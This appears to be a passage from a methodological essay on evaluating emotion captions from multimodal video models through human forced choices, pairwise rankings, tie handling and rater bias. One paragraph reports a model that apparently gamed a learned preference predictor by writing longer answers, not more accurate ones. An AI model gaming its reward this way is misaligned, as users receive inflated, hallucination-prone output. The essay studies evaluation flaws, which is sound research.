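Raters gave most of their votes for inconsistency to EmotionLLaMA, so they clearly did not choose at random. Carry-over from the emotion question also cannot explain why OLA and VITA 1.5 received few votes for inconsistency, since neither won many for emotion. Some connection between the answers is to be expected, because a caption that gets the emotion right may well contain fewer errors. But even weak carry-over could account for AVERE's tiny lead over OLA on inconsistency.

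Other layouts carry similar risks. Das Adhikary and colleagues put both ratings for all five captions on the same page as the video. They told participants to rate completeness and inconsistency independently, but a participant impressed by a detailed caption might still be lenient about its errors. *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* asked raters first to name the emotion that an explanation conveyed and then to score how well explanations reflected the emotion in the video. The first question may have encouraged raters to treat the second as a check on whether they had named the right emotion, and to pay even less attention to the evidence. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by making quality and hallucination separate tasks.

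The safest approach is to give each question to different raters. This costs more because more people have to watch the clip and read the captions. A cheaper option is to have the same raters answer all the questions on separate pages, in random order. Researchers can then estimate the carry-over from any consistent difference between the answers to a question when it came first and when it came later. If all the questions have to go on one page in a fixed order, the one about false statements should come first, before raters have chosen a favourite.

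### Choosing the best and rejecting the worst

The *AVERE* survey's votes for best and worst should not be treated as opposite ends of one scale, so a model with many votes for best and few for worst has not been confirmed twice. They could be treated that way if the survey compared two captions on a single criterion, because rejecting one caption would then mean choosing the other.

People may not treat choosing and rejecting as opposites. In *Choosing versus rejecting*, the psychologist Shafir (1993) gave people decisions about things like child custody, holidays and ice cream, and asked some which option they would choose and others which they would reject. Often one option was "enriched", with more good points and more bad points, while the other was "impoverished", or fairly average in every respect. People tended to both choose and reject the enriched option relatively more often. Shafir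 proposed that people give more weight to good points when choosing and to bad points when rejecting. He extended the findings to decisions with more than two options.

A long caption with five accurate cues and one invented cue resembles an enriched option, and a bland caption such as OLA's for the arguing woman resembles an impoverished one. If Shafir is right, the detailed caption could get more votes than the bland one for both best and worst. The results fit this pattern, since EmotionLLaMA received more votes than OLA for cues and far more for inconsistencies. But the two questions used different criteria, which could produce the same pattern without any psychological effect.

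*Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat Shafir's experiments and one with mixed results. One of the failures, Klein and colleagues' *Many Labs 2* (2018), found a small effect in the opposite direction. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues reused the original descriptions and failed to reproduce some of the results.

In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied that several features in those descriptions had changed over three decades from attractive to unattractive or the reverse. They reproduced the original findings with updated descriptions. Their explanation is plausible, but an effect that depends so heavily on the descriptions may not carry over to captions. Researchers should test whether it does, for example by asking half the raters which of two captions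 is more accurate and the other half which is less accurate.

When raters choose the best and worst of six captions, the votes for best can't be used to work out the votes for worst, even if raters are perfectly consistent, because a caption that everyone ranks third gets no votes for either. A model can also get no votes for worst while hallucinating in every caption, as long as another model always hallucinates more. Researchers who want to show that their model produces the fewest false statements should therefore ask raters which caption contains the fewest.

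## What a forced choice measures, and why it is not a hallucination rate

In a forced choice, raters compare captions with one another, so a model's vote share only describes its position relative to the other models in the survey. It would not show the model's hallucination rate, the percentage of its captions that contain at least one hallucination, even if researchers worded their question perfectly and raters never missed an error.

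AVERE received 4.67% of the votes for the most inconsistencies. Almost any hallucination rate could produce that figure, so it does not mean that about one in twenty of its captions contains a hallucination.

### The same votes from very different captions

In a hypothetical study, raters compare captions from two models, A and B, and pick the caption with more errors. They count the errors perfectly and guess when the counts are equal.

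| Model A's captions | Model B's captions | Votes for A as worst | Votes for B as worst |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Four errors in each | One error in each | 100% | 0% |
| One error in each | No errors | 100% | 0% |
| No errors | No errors | about 50% | about 50% |
| Four errors in each | Four errors in each | about 50% | about 50% |
| One error in each | Two errors in 60%, none in the rest | 40% | 60% |

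In the top row, model B gets no votes even though it hallucinates in every caption. It also gets no votes in the next row, where all its captions are accurate. When neither model makes any errors, raters still have to pick one caption as the worst, so each model gets about half the votes.

The bottom row is the most troubling because the votes rank the models in the wrong order. Model A hallucinates in every caption and model B in only 60% of its captions, but B gets more votes because its captions contain more errors than A's on the clips where B hallucinates.

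The same caution applies to votes for the best caption. AVERE received 54.74% of the votes on the emotion question, but this does not mean that it described the emotion correctly on 55% of the clips.

Chaubey and colleagues' results show that votes and scores can give quite different impressions of a model. Besides running the survey, they had GPT-4o score the models' EMER captions for hallucination, with higher scores for fewer hallucinations. OLA and VideoLLaMA 2 scored almost the same (4.22 and 4.23), but VideoLLaMA 2 received almost three times as many votes for the most inconsistencies. Qwen 2.5 Omni scored 6.21, second to AVERE's 6.75, but raters called its captions the most inconsistent nearly twice as often as OLA's.

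GPT-4o may have judged OLA too harshly, because OLA's captions describe hair, clothes and lighting that a reference description could easily leave out. It's also possible that OLA's captions contain many errors but another model's were usually worse. A vote for the worst caption doesn't show which one the rater thought was second worst.

### Removing one model from the table

Because vote shares are relative, they depend on which other models are in the survey. A rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 gives a way to estimate by how much. Each option i has a positive strength v, and the probability that someone picks it from a set S is its share of the total strength:

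$$P(i \mid S)=\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\in S} v_j}$$

When raters choose the worst caption, v stands for how inconsistent a model's captions seem. Under Luce's rule, the ratio between two models' shares of the votes stays the same whatever other models are in the set. VideoLLaMA 2 received 2.8 times as many votes as OLA, and it should still do so if the researchers remove a third model.

This lets us estimate the results without EmotionLLaMA, which received most of the votes. The other five models' shares add up to 41.80%, so dividing each share by 41.80% gives the new one. AVERE's new share is 4.67 / 41.80, or 11.2%.

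| Model | All six models | Without EmotionLLaMA |
|---|---:|---:|
| EmotionLLaMA | 68.61% | – |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 15.38% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 10.13% | 24.2% |
| VITA 1.5 | 6.04% | 14.4% |
| OLA | 5.58% | 13.3% |
| AVERE | 4.67% | 11.2% |
| Even split | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Without EmotionLLaMA, AVERE's share of the votes more than doubles, even though its captions have not changed. Its share is a little over a quarter of an even share with six models, and a little over half with five. AVERE still does best, but its 4.67% looks low partly because EmotionLLaMA received so many votes. Any research team could make its model look better on this question by adding a very poor competitor.

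The column total of 110.41% may be due to a misprint in EmotionLLaMA's share. Such a misprint would not affect the new column, which does not use that share, but extra ticks for the other models would affect it.

### When similar captions split the vote

Luce's rule assumes that if an option is removed, the people who chose it will divide among the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares. This assumption often fails when some of the options are very similar.

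Suppose 60% of raters like detailed captions and 40% like short ones. A survey offers two detailed captions, from nearly identical models, and one short caption. The detailed captions get 30% each, so the short one wins with 40%. If the researchers remove one detailed caption, the other should get all 60% and win. Luce's rule predicts that it would get only 30/70, or 43%, and still lose.

When raters pick the worst caption, models that make the same mistake can split the votes against it. For the video of the arguing woman, VideoLLaMA 2's caption mentions crying and EmotionLLaMA's mentions tears, neither of which is in the reference description. A rater who objects to the invented crying can pick only one of the two captions, so each is likely to get fewer votes than if the other were absent. Text priors push models towards the same inventions, so this could happen often.

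Vote splitting also makes the recalculated shares uncertain. If most of EmotionLLaMA's voters would have chosen VideoLLaMA 2 next, AVERE's share would be lower than 11.2%. After scaling the column to add up to 100%, AVERE's share could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of EmotionLLaMA's voters would have chosen it next, to about 66%, if all of them would have.

If the survey had included AVERE's base model, vote splitting could have reduced AVERE's share of the votes on the emotion question. In the two sample clips that Chaubey and colleagues present, the base model's captions begin with the same words as AVERE's and name the same emotions, so the base model would probably have taken most of its votes from AVERE. A separate comparison between the two models would have been the best way to test the final training step.

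### Comparing captions two at a time

Votes can't split between similar captions when there are only two on the page. Researchers can show raters every pair of models separately and combine the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength score. The probability that model i beats model j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

where θ is a model's strength. This is Luce's rule for a set of two.

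For example, suppose raters choose the caption with fewer false statements. Model A wins 60 of 90 comparisons with model B, a ratio of 2 to 1. Model B wins 60 of 80 comparisons with model C, a ratio of 3 to 1. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C fit both results exactly. They also predict that A would beat C in 6/7 (about 86%) of comparisons, even though no one has compared the two.

Real results rarely fit exactly. If A beat C only 70% of the time, no set of strengths would match all three results, so the researchers would use the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A single score per model also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That could happen if raters notice different kinds of error in different pairs.

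Bradley–Terry scores are still relative. Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 give the same win probabilities as 6, 3 and 1. With either set of scores, all three models could hallucinate in nearly every caption or in hardly any.

The pairwise form makes close results easier to interpret. If Luce's rule holds for the *AVERE* survey, raters who saw only AVERE's and OLA's captions would call AVERE's more inconsistent about 46% of the time (4.67 / (4.67 + 5.58)), close to the 50% expected from random choice.

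The main drawback is the cost. Lian and colleagues point out that comparing M models on N clips takes

$$\binom{M}{2}\times N=\frac{M(M-1)}{2}\times N$$

comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing them on all 332 EMER clips would take 4,980 comparisons, even with only one rater for each. At 142 seconds each, the average for CapArena's image captions, that would be about 196 hours of work. Each caption would also appear in five pairs, so the roughly 410 words of captions for the smiling woman would become about 2,050 words of reading.

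Researchers can skip some pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model only needs a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other. A team that mainly wants to test its own model can compare it with each of its five competitors and skip the other ten pairs, which cuts the total to 1,660.

### What to do about ties

Many pairwise studies let raters call a tie, so they are not strictly forced choices. The tie option matters more as models improve. Suppose model A hallucinates in 5% of its captions and model B in 2%, and the errors occur independently. Both captions would be accurate on about 93% of clips, and raters without a tie option would have to guess on those. They would pick A's caption as the worse one 51.5% of the time and B's 48.5%, which looks almost even although A hallucinates two and a half times as often.

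Lian and colleagues offered a tie option when they built EmoPrefer-Data, a set of human preferences between descriptions of people's emotions. They took 1,368 short clips that appear in two existing collections and paired each clip's two descriptions. The three annotators were master's students from their lab who study emotion recognition and had passed a 12-clip test like the one for *OV-MER*. For each pair, the annotators chose the description that better captured the person's emotional state or called a tie.

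Average agreement between two annotators was 69.31% without ties and 59.23% with them. Lian and colleagues conclude that ties are more ambiguous than clear preferences. That may be true, but part of the drop comes from having more answers to choose from. Two people answering at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three equally popular ones. Both results are therefore about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If only a tenth of the answers were ties, chance agreement would be higher, and the result with ties would be about 30% of the way.

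They then kept only the pairs on which all three annotators gave the same answer. The published percentages fit a total of 574 pairs, or 42% of the original 1,368:

| Unanimous answer | Share of pairs kept | Pairs, if the total is 574 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First description better | 50.17% | 288 |
| Second description better | 47.91% | 275 |
| Tie | 1.92% | 11 |

Ties were much more common before the disputed pairs were dropped, so the remaining pairs make the annotators look far more decisive than they were. If the no-ties agreement figure excludes every pair that either annotator called a tie, then on average at least one of any two annotators must have called a tie on about 15% of pairs or more.

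Lian and colleagues had a good reason to drop the clips that raters disagreed on, since they wanted reliable answers for testing whether AI models can predict human preferences. Dropping them would be misleading in a study that compares captioning models. Suppose raters unanimously prefer model A on 30 of 100 clips and model B on 10, and split evenly on the other 60. Model A wins 60% of the votes overall, but 75% if the researchers drop those 60. Researchers who drop clips should report how many, along with the result for the full set.

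The table also shows that raters can have preferences even when the overall result is almost even. Neither collection of descriptions was clearly better overall, but all three annotators preferred the same description on nearly every clip that remained.

To include ties in the ranking, Lian and colleagues add a number β to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j+\beta},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\beta}{\theta_i+\theta_j+\beta}$$

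They choose the strengths that maximize the probability of all the results together. If w, l and t are the numbers of times that model i beats, loses to and ties with model j, this probability is proportional to

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i<j}P(i\text{ beats }j)^{w_{ij}}\,P(j\text{ beats }i)^{l_{ij}}\,P(\text{tie})^{t_{ij}}$$

With strengths of 6 and 3 and β = 1, model A beats model B 60% of the time, loses 30% and ties 10%.

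Under this formula, model A, with a strength of 6, would tie with model C, with a strength of 1, in 1/8 of comparisons (12.5%), but two models that both had a strength of 6 would tie in only 1/13 (7.7%). Ties should be more common between evenly matched models. The statistician Roger Davidson published a version in 1970 that replaces β with a multiple of the square root of the product of the two strengths. It makes ties more common between evenly matched models, so it is probably a better choice for captions.

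No formula can recover what a rater meant by a tie. Both captions may be accurate, or both may be full of errors. Lian and colleagues print an example in which an AI model acting as the judge decided that neither description matched the clip, and its answer went into the results as a tie. A study of hallucination can separate the two cases by offering four answers:

> Which caption makes more false statements about what can be seen or heard in the clip?
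>
> - The first caption
> - The second caption
> - Both make the same number, and at least one each
> - Neither makes any

These answers also set limits on the hallucination rate, whereas a vote share alone would not rule out any rate. Suppose raters say that model A's caption has more false statements on 20% of clips, that model B's has more on 30%, that both have the same number on 10%, and that neither has any on 40%. Model A's captions then contain a false statement on at least 30% of clips, the 20% where its caption is worse and the 10% where the two are equally bad. On the 30% where model B's caption is worse, model A's may or may not contain one. Model A's hallucination rate is therefore between 30% and 60%, provided that raters notice the errors.

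### Ranking captions by how much they hallucinate

Asking raters to rank all the captions gives more information than asking them to pick the best or worst one. A full ranking of six captions shows which caption the rater prefers in each of the 15 pairs. It also records the position of a caption that everyone ranks third, which would never be picked as best or worst.

*VidHal* (Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) tested whether people can rank captions by degree of hallucination. Its dataset contains 1,000 videos, each with one accurate caption and two hallucinated ones, written by GPT-4o. The errors concern details such as changes in an object's colour, its direction of movement or the order of events. One hallucinated caption is meant to be further from the truth than the other.

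The researchers had an average of 15 people rank the three captions for each of 100 randomly chosen videos. The majority ranking matched the intended order for 87% of the videos. Three captions can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match about 17% of the time.

This is good evidence that a group can rank captions by degree of hallucination when the differences are deliberate. It does not mean that individual raters were right 87% of the time. If each rater independently gave the intended order 65% of the time, more than half of a group of 15 would do so on about 89% of videos. Results based on one or two rankings per clip are therefore likely to be much less reliable. Captions from real models are also harder to rank, because they differ in length and style and contain several kinds of error at once.

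Choong and colleagues considered a hallucination milder if someone would be more likely to confuse the false detail with the true one. If a light changes from green to red, for example, a caption that says it changed to orange is a milder hallucination than one that says it changed to blue. But a developer may worry more about the mild errors, because people searching a video library are unlikely to notice them.

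A ranking has the same main limitation as a forced choice, because the caption ranked first can still contain hallucinations. Each *VidHal* set includes an accurate caption, which suggests a partial solution. Researchers could add a carefully checked caption to every set and report how often raters rank each model's caption below it.

Another solution is to add a measurement that does not depend on the other captions, as *RefCaptioner* (2026) does. Its model receives a video and several reference images, and must mark which phrase in its caption each image illustrates. Three graduate-level researchers ranked anonymized captions from five models for 40 videos by overall preference and naturalness. They also judged whether each image was attached to the right phrase. Adding a poor sixth model could change the other models' average ranks, but not their percentages of correctly placed images.

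### How disagreement pulls vote shares together

Most of the examples so far assume that raters recognize the better caption when there is one. Vote shares are harder to interpret when raters disagree, and people seem to disagree more when they judge answers about pictures, video or sound.

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement between annotators for AI models that follow instructions. For each type of task, 10 annotators chose the better response in each of 100 pairs. The study also measured agreement when the annotations included written feedback on each response's strengths and weaknesses, with suggested improvements.

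| What the model received | Agreement, choice only | Agreement with written feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text and images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text and video | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text and audio | 61.8% | 68.6% |

Agreement was about 11 points lower for images, video and audio than for text alone. The tasks were mostly questions and instructions, and the study did not use the same prompts for each medium, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap. Written feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points. Describing what is wrong with a response may make annotators look more closely, but some of the feedback came from AI models and may have steered annotators towards the same answer.

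These percentages sound worse than they are. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If agreement means how often two annotators gave the same answer, annotators judging answers about video, who agreed 62.1% of the time, would pick the better one about three times out of four (a p of about 0.75). Agreement of 73.2% would correspond to a p of about 0.84.

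With raters like these, a captioning model that produced the better caption for every clip would still win only about 75% of the votes. A model that was better on only three-quarters of the clips would win the same share if its raters were always right. Another reason to report rater agreement alongside the votes is that it helps distinguish these cases, since it would be about 62% in the first and 100% in the second.

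### What a forced choice does well

A forced choice is good at separating captions that would receive the same rating. If two captions of the sad man both describe his mood and his frown, a rater might give each of them 4 out of 5, even if one also says he is looking up when he is looking down. Seeing the captions together draws attention to the difference, and CapArena switched from ratings to pairs for a similar reason. A forced choice also avoids the problem that one rater's 4 may be another's 3, because each rater only decides which caption is better. No one has to write a reference description either, since raters check the captions against the clip.

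These advantages make a forced choice useful for a developer who has to pick one of two models or check whether a new version is better. The developer doesn't need an exact hallucination rate for that, as long as raters are asked about false statements and can say when neither caption contains any.

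## Instructing raters: what they overlook, what sways them and what instructions change

A forced choice between captions can reveal hallucinations only if raters notice them. Raters often don't, and a caption's length or tone can influence their choice. Clearer instructions seem to help, but researchers usually judge instructions by whether they increase agreement among raters, who can agree and still be wrong.

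### How many errors raters miss

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of text, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Crowdworkers judged language models' answers to three kinds of request: to summarize a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. One group marked each answer for ten types of error, including factual errors and inconsistencies (places where the answer changed or misrepresented information in the request). A different group scored the overall quality of the same 900 answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

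The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had a much smaller effect. A refusal is easy to see, but finding a factual error takes work. An overall score can therefore be high even if many of the answers are wrong.

In a second experiment, with 1,500 answers, Hosking and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers were finding the errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer in either an authoritative, persuasive way or a cautious, uncertain way, and compared the results with ordinary answers. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers for errors. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

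| Tone of the answers | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers in every row, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The crowdworkers marked factual errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers marked them about half as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones.

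The researchers' sample was too small to establish that assertive answers contained factual errors more often than cautious ones. Their percentages fit 14 of 57 assertive answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones. They also acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for inconsistencies are more relevant to captions than those for factual errors. A crowdworker might have to search the web to find a factual error, but the request needed to check for inconsistencies was on the same page as the answer, much as a clip is on the same page as its captions. Crowdworkers still marked inconsistencies in only 5.0% of ordinary answers, a third of the researchers' figure.

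The way the researchers combined the marks may have made the crowdworkers look less observant than they were. In the first experiment, four people marked each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. The second experiment used a similar set-up. Suppose each person independently notices 30% of errors. The majority rule would then record only about 22% of them, close to what the crowdworkers managed for factual errors in ordinary answers. At least one of the four would notice an error 76% of the time:

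$$1-(1-0.3)^4\approx 0.76$$

When raters look for hallucinations, a majority vote discards a correct report whenever most of them missed the error. It is better to collect every detail that any rater reports as false and have someone check each one against the clip, which also removes false alarms. A majority vote is sensible for matters of opinion, such as whether a wall adds to a gloomy mood.

### Long captions and fine details

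Training doesn't solve the problem completely. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had people correct AI-written video captions. The finished captions run to 200–400 words. The annotators had backgrounds in fields such as filmmaking and spent a month in paid training, but they could still miss fine details of position and movement. For example, a man facing the camera who moves to his left moves towards the right of the frame, and people easily mix up the two. People also overlook the slight shake of a handheld camera.

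Cen and colleagues do not report how often annotators missed such things, but they give indirect evidence. They trained a model on the annotators' corrections and tested whether it could distinguish a corrected caption from the original draft. It succeeded 73.1% of the time when trained on the annotators' first attempts, and 89.8% when trained on corrections that a second person had reviewed. The first attempts must have left a fair number of mistakes for the reviewers to find.

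The raters who compared the six AVERE captions for the smiling woman had a similar amount to read, and Chaubey and colleagues do not mention any training for them.

Preference studies could easily adopt a method from Cen and colleagues, whose annotators labelled features of the video that people tend to overlook, such as camera shake, before seeing a caption. The annotators also dealt with the subject, scene, movement, spatial layout and camera work separately. Raters of emotional captions could similarly check claims about the face first, then the body, the sound and the setting.

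Neither study measures how often raters miss an invented cue such as the sad man's tears. A research team can find out by planting errors. It takes captions that it has checked carefully, adds an invented cue to some of them, and counts how often raters notice. This also makes it possible to correct a hallucination rate for missed errors. If raters notice a share s of the captions with planted errors and wrongly flag a share f of the accurate ones, the share q that they flag in the main study depends on the true hallucination rate h:

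$$q=hs+(1-h)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose raters flag 20% of a model's captions. If they catch 60% of planted errors and flag 5% of accurate captions, then about 27% of the model's captions contain errors. This estimate requires planted errors that resemble the ones models invent. An obvious error, such as an elephant added to an indoor scene, is easy to catch and would make the raters look far more observant than they are.

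### Longer captions

Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive. *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning* (Jiang, Dale and Lu, 2025) found a similar preference for captions. It reported two experiments with a total of 378 undergraduates. In the first, 192 students imagined that they were journalists choosing captions for 136 news photographs. Each photograph came with its original caption, written by a journalist at the broadcaster Voice of America, and one by GPT-4V.

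Students who saw only the photographs chose GPT-4V's caption 53.49% of the time. Those who also saw the news articles chose GPT-4V's caption 61.33% of the time, but GPT-4V had also received the articles when writing the captions for this group. In the second experiment, 186 other students tried to identify the AI caption. Those without the articles were right about 71% of the time, while those with the articles did no better than chance.

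Jiang and colleagues then looked for features of the captions that predicted the students' preferences, and length was the strongest predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in length (a measure of how much the captions' lengths typically varied) multiplied the odds that a student would reject a caption by 0.65. For two otherwise evenly matched captions, that raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to about 61%. An increase of one standard deviation in an automatic measure of how well a caption matched its photograph raises the chance only to about 56%. The researchers had asked GPT-4V for around 25 words, so length mattered even among short captions.

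This doesn't prove that the students were biased, because a longer news caption may tell readers more, which is a good reason to choose it. The experiments also didn't measure hallucination, so they can't show whether length led anyone to overlook an error.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, describe why a preference for length could be a problem. They collected 10,000 human preferences between answers about images, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions to train the model that wrote the answers. The answers' general quality score rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but their score on a hallucination test stayed at 1.8. The researchers think the model had learned to score higher with the predictor by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones. They note that users may like longer answers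 too, although these tend to contain more hallucinations. The predictor stood in for human raters, so the result does not show how people would have responded to the longer answers.

Cheng and colleagues told raters not to favour longer captions. Researchers can also reduce the differences in length by asking every model for about the same number of words. Jiang and colleagues did this by matching GPT-4V's captions to the average length of the journalists' captions.

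### Tone and style in the AVERE captions

In the experiment on tone, answers that seemed more assertive also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the effect could run in either direction, because good answers may also seem more assertive. The correlation between complex language and overall quality was weaker, at 0.53. Poor grammar and spelling appeared in only about 1% of answers, too few to show any effect. Captions from current models are nearly all fluent, so differences in tone and layout probably matter more than differences in grammar.

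The AVERE survey's sample captions differ in these ways. For example, AVERE's caption names the emotion in its first sentence, while Qwen 2.5 Omni's starts in a chatty tone, hedges and ends with a question. These traits could affect the votes differently depending on the survey question.

Part of AVERE's advantage on the emotion question is legitimate, because raters are right to mark down a caption that names no emotion, such as VITA 1.5's for the smiling woman. But a rater reading six captions will also find the emotion in AVERE's caption first. A caption that names the same emotion in its fifth sentence is just as correct, and may lose only because the rater was skimming.

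Work by Hosking and colleagues suggests that style might affect raters' answers to the question about inconsistencies, although it should not. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, they included answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were off topic but no less factually accurate. Crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgments. Similarly, a rater who is put off by Qwen's chatty opening and closing question may be more inclined to find inconsistencies in the rest of the caption.

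However, style can't explain the main results for inconsistency. EmotionLLaMA's captions present hallucinations as plain facts, yet it received by far the most votes for inconsistency. OLA's caption for the arguing woman is vague about her mood, and OLA received few. A confident tone evidently did not stop raters from judging a caption with obvious errors inconsistent, though it could still have contributed to AVERE's tiny lead over OLA.

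Researchers can measure the effect of style by having an editor put all the captions in the same format, with the emotion first and the cues after it, and remove the greetings and questions. Half the raters see the originals and half the edited versions. If AVERE's share of the emotion votes fell from 55% to 45%, about ten points of its original share would be due to style. The editor has to keep the hedges, because "maybe a little anger" and "anger" are different claims.

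A comparison between AVERE and its base model would have needed little editing, because their sample captions are so alike in style.

### Position on the page

Raters who are tired or in a hurry may favour whichever caption comes first. Suppose two captions are equally good, but one rater in five picks the first without comparing them. If the order never changes, the first caption gets 60% of the votes.

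Shuffling the order for each rater brings this back to 50%, but it doesn't undo all the damage. Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two captions 80% of the time. With one rater in five still picking whichever comes first, the better caption wins only 74%:

$$0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.8=0.74$$

Shuffling therefore removes the unfair advantage but leaves the models looking more alike than they are. Researchers should record where each caption appeared so they can check how often raters chose the first one. They can also show fewer captions at a time. Hosking and colleagues showed answers in pairs because they expected five full answers at once to be harder work and less engaging.

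### What better instructions changed

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) gives figures from before and after a change in instructions. It tests AI models that judge other models' answers about images, including long captions, and needed reliable human judgments for comparison. Three expert annotators decided whether each of two answers was correct and then which was better.

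In pilot rounds, annotators often disagreed. Some flagged ambiguous details, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. They also needed a rule for answers that were true but nearly empty, such as "this is a photo of a person" when the request was for a detailed caption. The researchers rewrote the instructions so that annotators would look for omissions as well as errors, but only major ones. They also listed the kinds of error to look for, such as a critical misunderstanding of the image.

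After these changes, the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The rate of "non-disagreement" about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%. If non-disagreement meant only that the three annotators did not give three different answers, random choices among "first", "second" and "about equal" would score 78%. Yasunaga and colleagues probably used a stricter definition, but they don't state it exactly. They also don't say whether annotators judged the same examples before and after the changes. Practice or easier examples could account for some of the improvement.

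These figures show that annotators agreed more, not that they were right more often. If all three annotators overlook the sad man's invented tears, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reached what the researchers call good agreement on factual errors (0.64 after correcting for chance), but crowdworkers recruited in the same way for the second experiment missed most of the factual errors the researchers found.

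Agreement can even rise when annotators learn nothing. Suppose three people each mark answers as wrong completely at random, with probability p. The chance that all three agree is

$$p^3+(1-p)^3$$

With p at 15%, they agree about 62% of the time. If new instructions make them more lenient and p falls to 9%, they agree about 75% of the time. These figures are almost the same as in the real study, although these three people never look at the images. The real annotators were clearly doing more than marking at random. Of the 1,277 pairs of this kind in the finished test, 623 have one answer judged correct and one judged incorrect, and random marks at such low rates would rarely produce such a pair.

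Both changes to the instructions have drawbacks for a study of hallucination. Telling raters to ignore minor errors will raise agreement partly by excluding small invented details, such as a slight frown, that are easy to miss or argue about. Combining omissions with errors makes it impossible to tell whether a caption failed for saying something false or for saying too little. A better rule, suggested by the garage floor example, is to count a detail as false only if the clip contradicts it, however small the detail, and to let raters answer "can't tell" when the clip doesn't settle it.

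Instructions can also change what people take into account in an overall score. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these scores followed the errors more closely than those from people who had never seen the list of errors. Some of this difference may come from people keeping their overall scores consistent with the errors they had just marked. Even so, an overall preference collected after a list of errors is a different measurement from one collected without it, and a published study should state which it used.

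### Asking for fewer hallucinations

Sun and colleagues told crowdworkers to look specifically for hallucinations when they collected their 10,000 preferences between answers about images. In *LPOI*, Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) also told crowdworkers to look for them, to test a training method meant to reduce hallucination. They compared answers to 80 questions about images from two versions of the same model, one trained with their method and one with an existing method. Three workers judged each pair of answers.

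| | Sun and colleagues | Pesaran zadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a hallucination | An inaccuracy that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports | Something incorrect, misleading or made up that seems plausible |
| Main question | Which response has fewer hallucinations? | Which response is more reliable and accurate? |
| Ties | Allowed, followed by a question about which response is more helpful or less incorrect | Allowed if the responses are identical or both incorrect |
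| Written reason | No | Yes |
| Examples | Three, with explanations | One sample reason |
| Cost or pay per comparison | About $0.30 in total cost | $0.25 in pay |

Cheng and colleagues let their annotators decide how many correct details make up for an invented one. Under Sun and colleagues' instructions, no number is enough, because the response with fewer hallucinations wins however dull it is, and helpfulness only breaks ties. The instructions are inconsistent about when to use this tie-break. Workers read in the introduction that they should consider helpfulness when both responses are free of hallucinations, but the second question applies to any tie, including one between two responses with three errors each. A study that uses this format should report the answers to the two questions separately, so that readers can tell how many wins came from accuracy and how many from helpfulness.

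Pesaran zadeh and colleagues gave workers contradictory instructions. Under the heading "Choose a Response with Less Hallucination", they told workers that the chosen answer need not be perfect as long as it is better than the other, but also that they should choose a tie if both answers are factually incorrect. If one caption of the sad man invents tears and another invents tears, a phone and a second person, the caption with only the tears wins under the first rule, but the two captions tie under the second.

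The workers still agreed fairly well, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.627 to 0.823 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They may have interpreted the rules the same way, but the scores don't show which interpretation they used. This matters because ratings under the second rule don't distinguish a model that makes one mistake from one that makes several.

Requiring workers to write a reason is worth copying. The researchers read the reasons to check that workers were taking the task seriously. In a study of hallucination, researchers could also use the reasons to see which details raters thought were false and check those details against the clip.

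### Examples that may teach the wrong lesson

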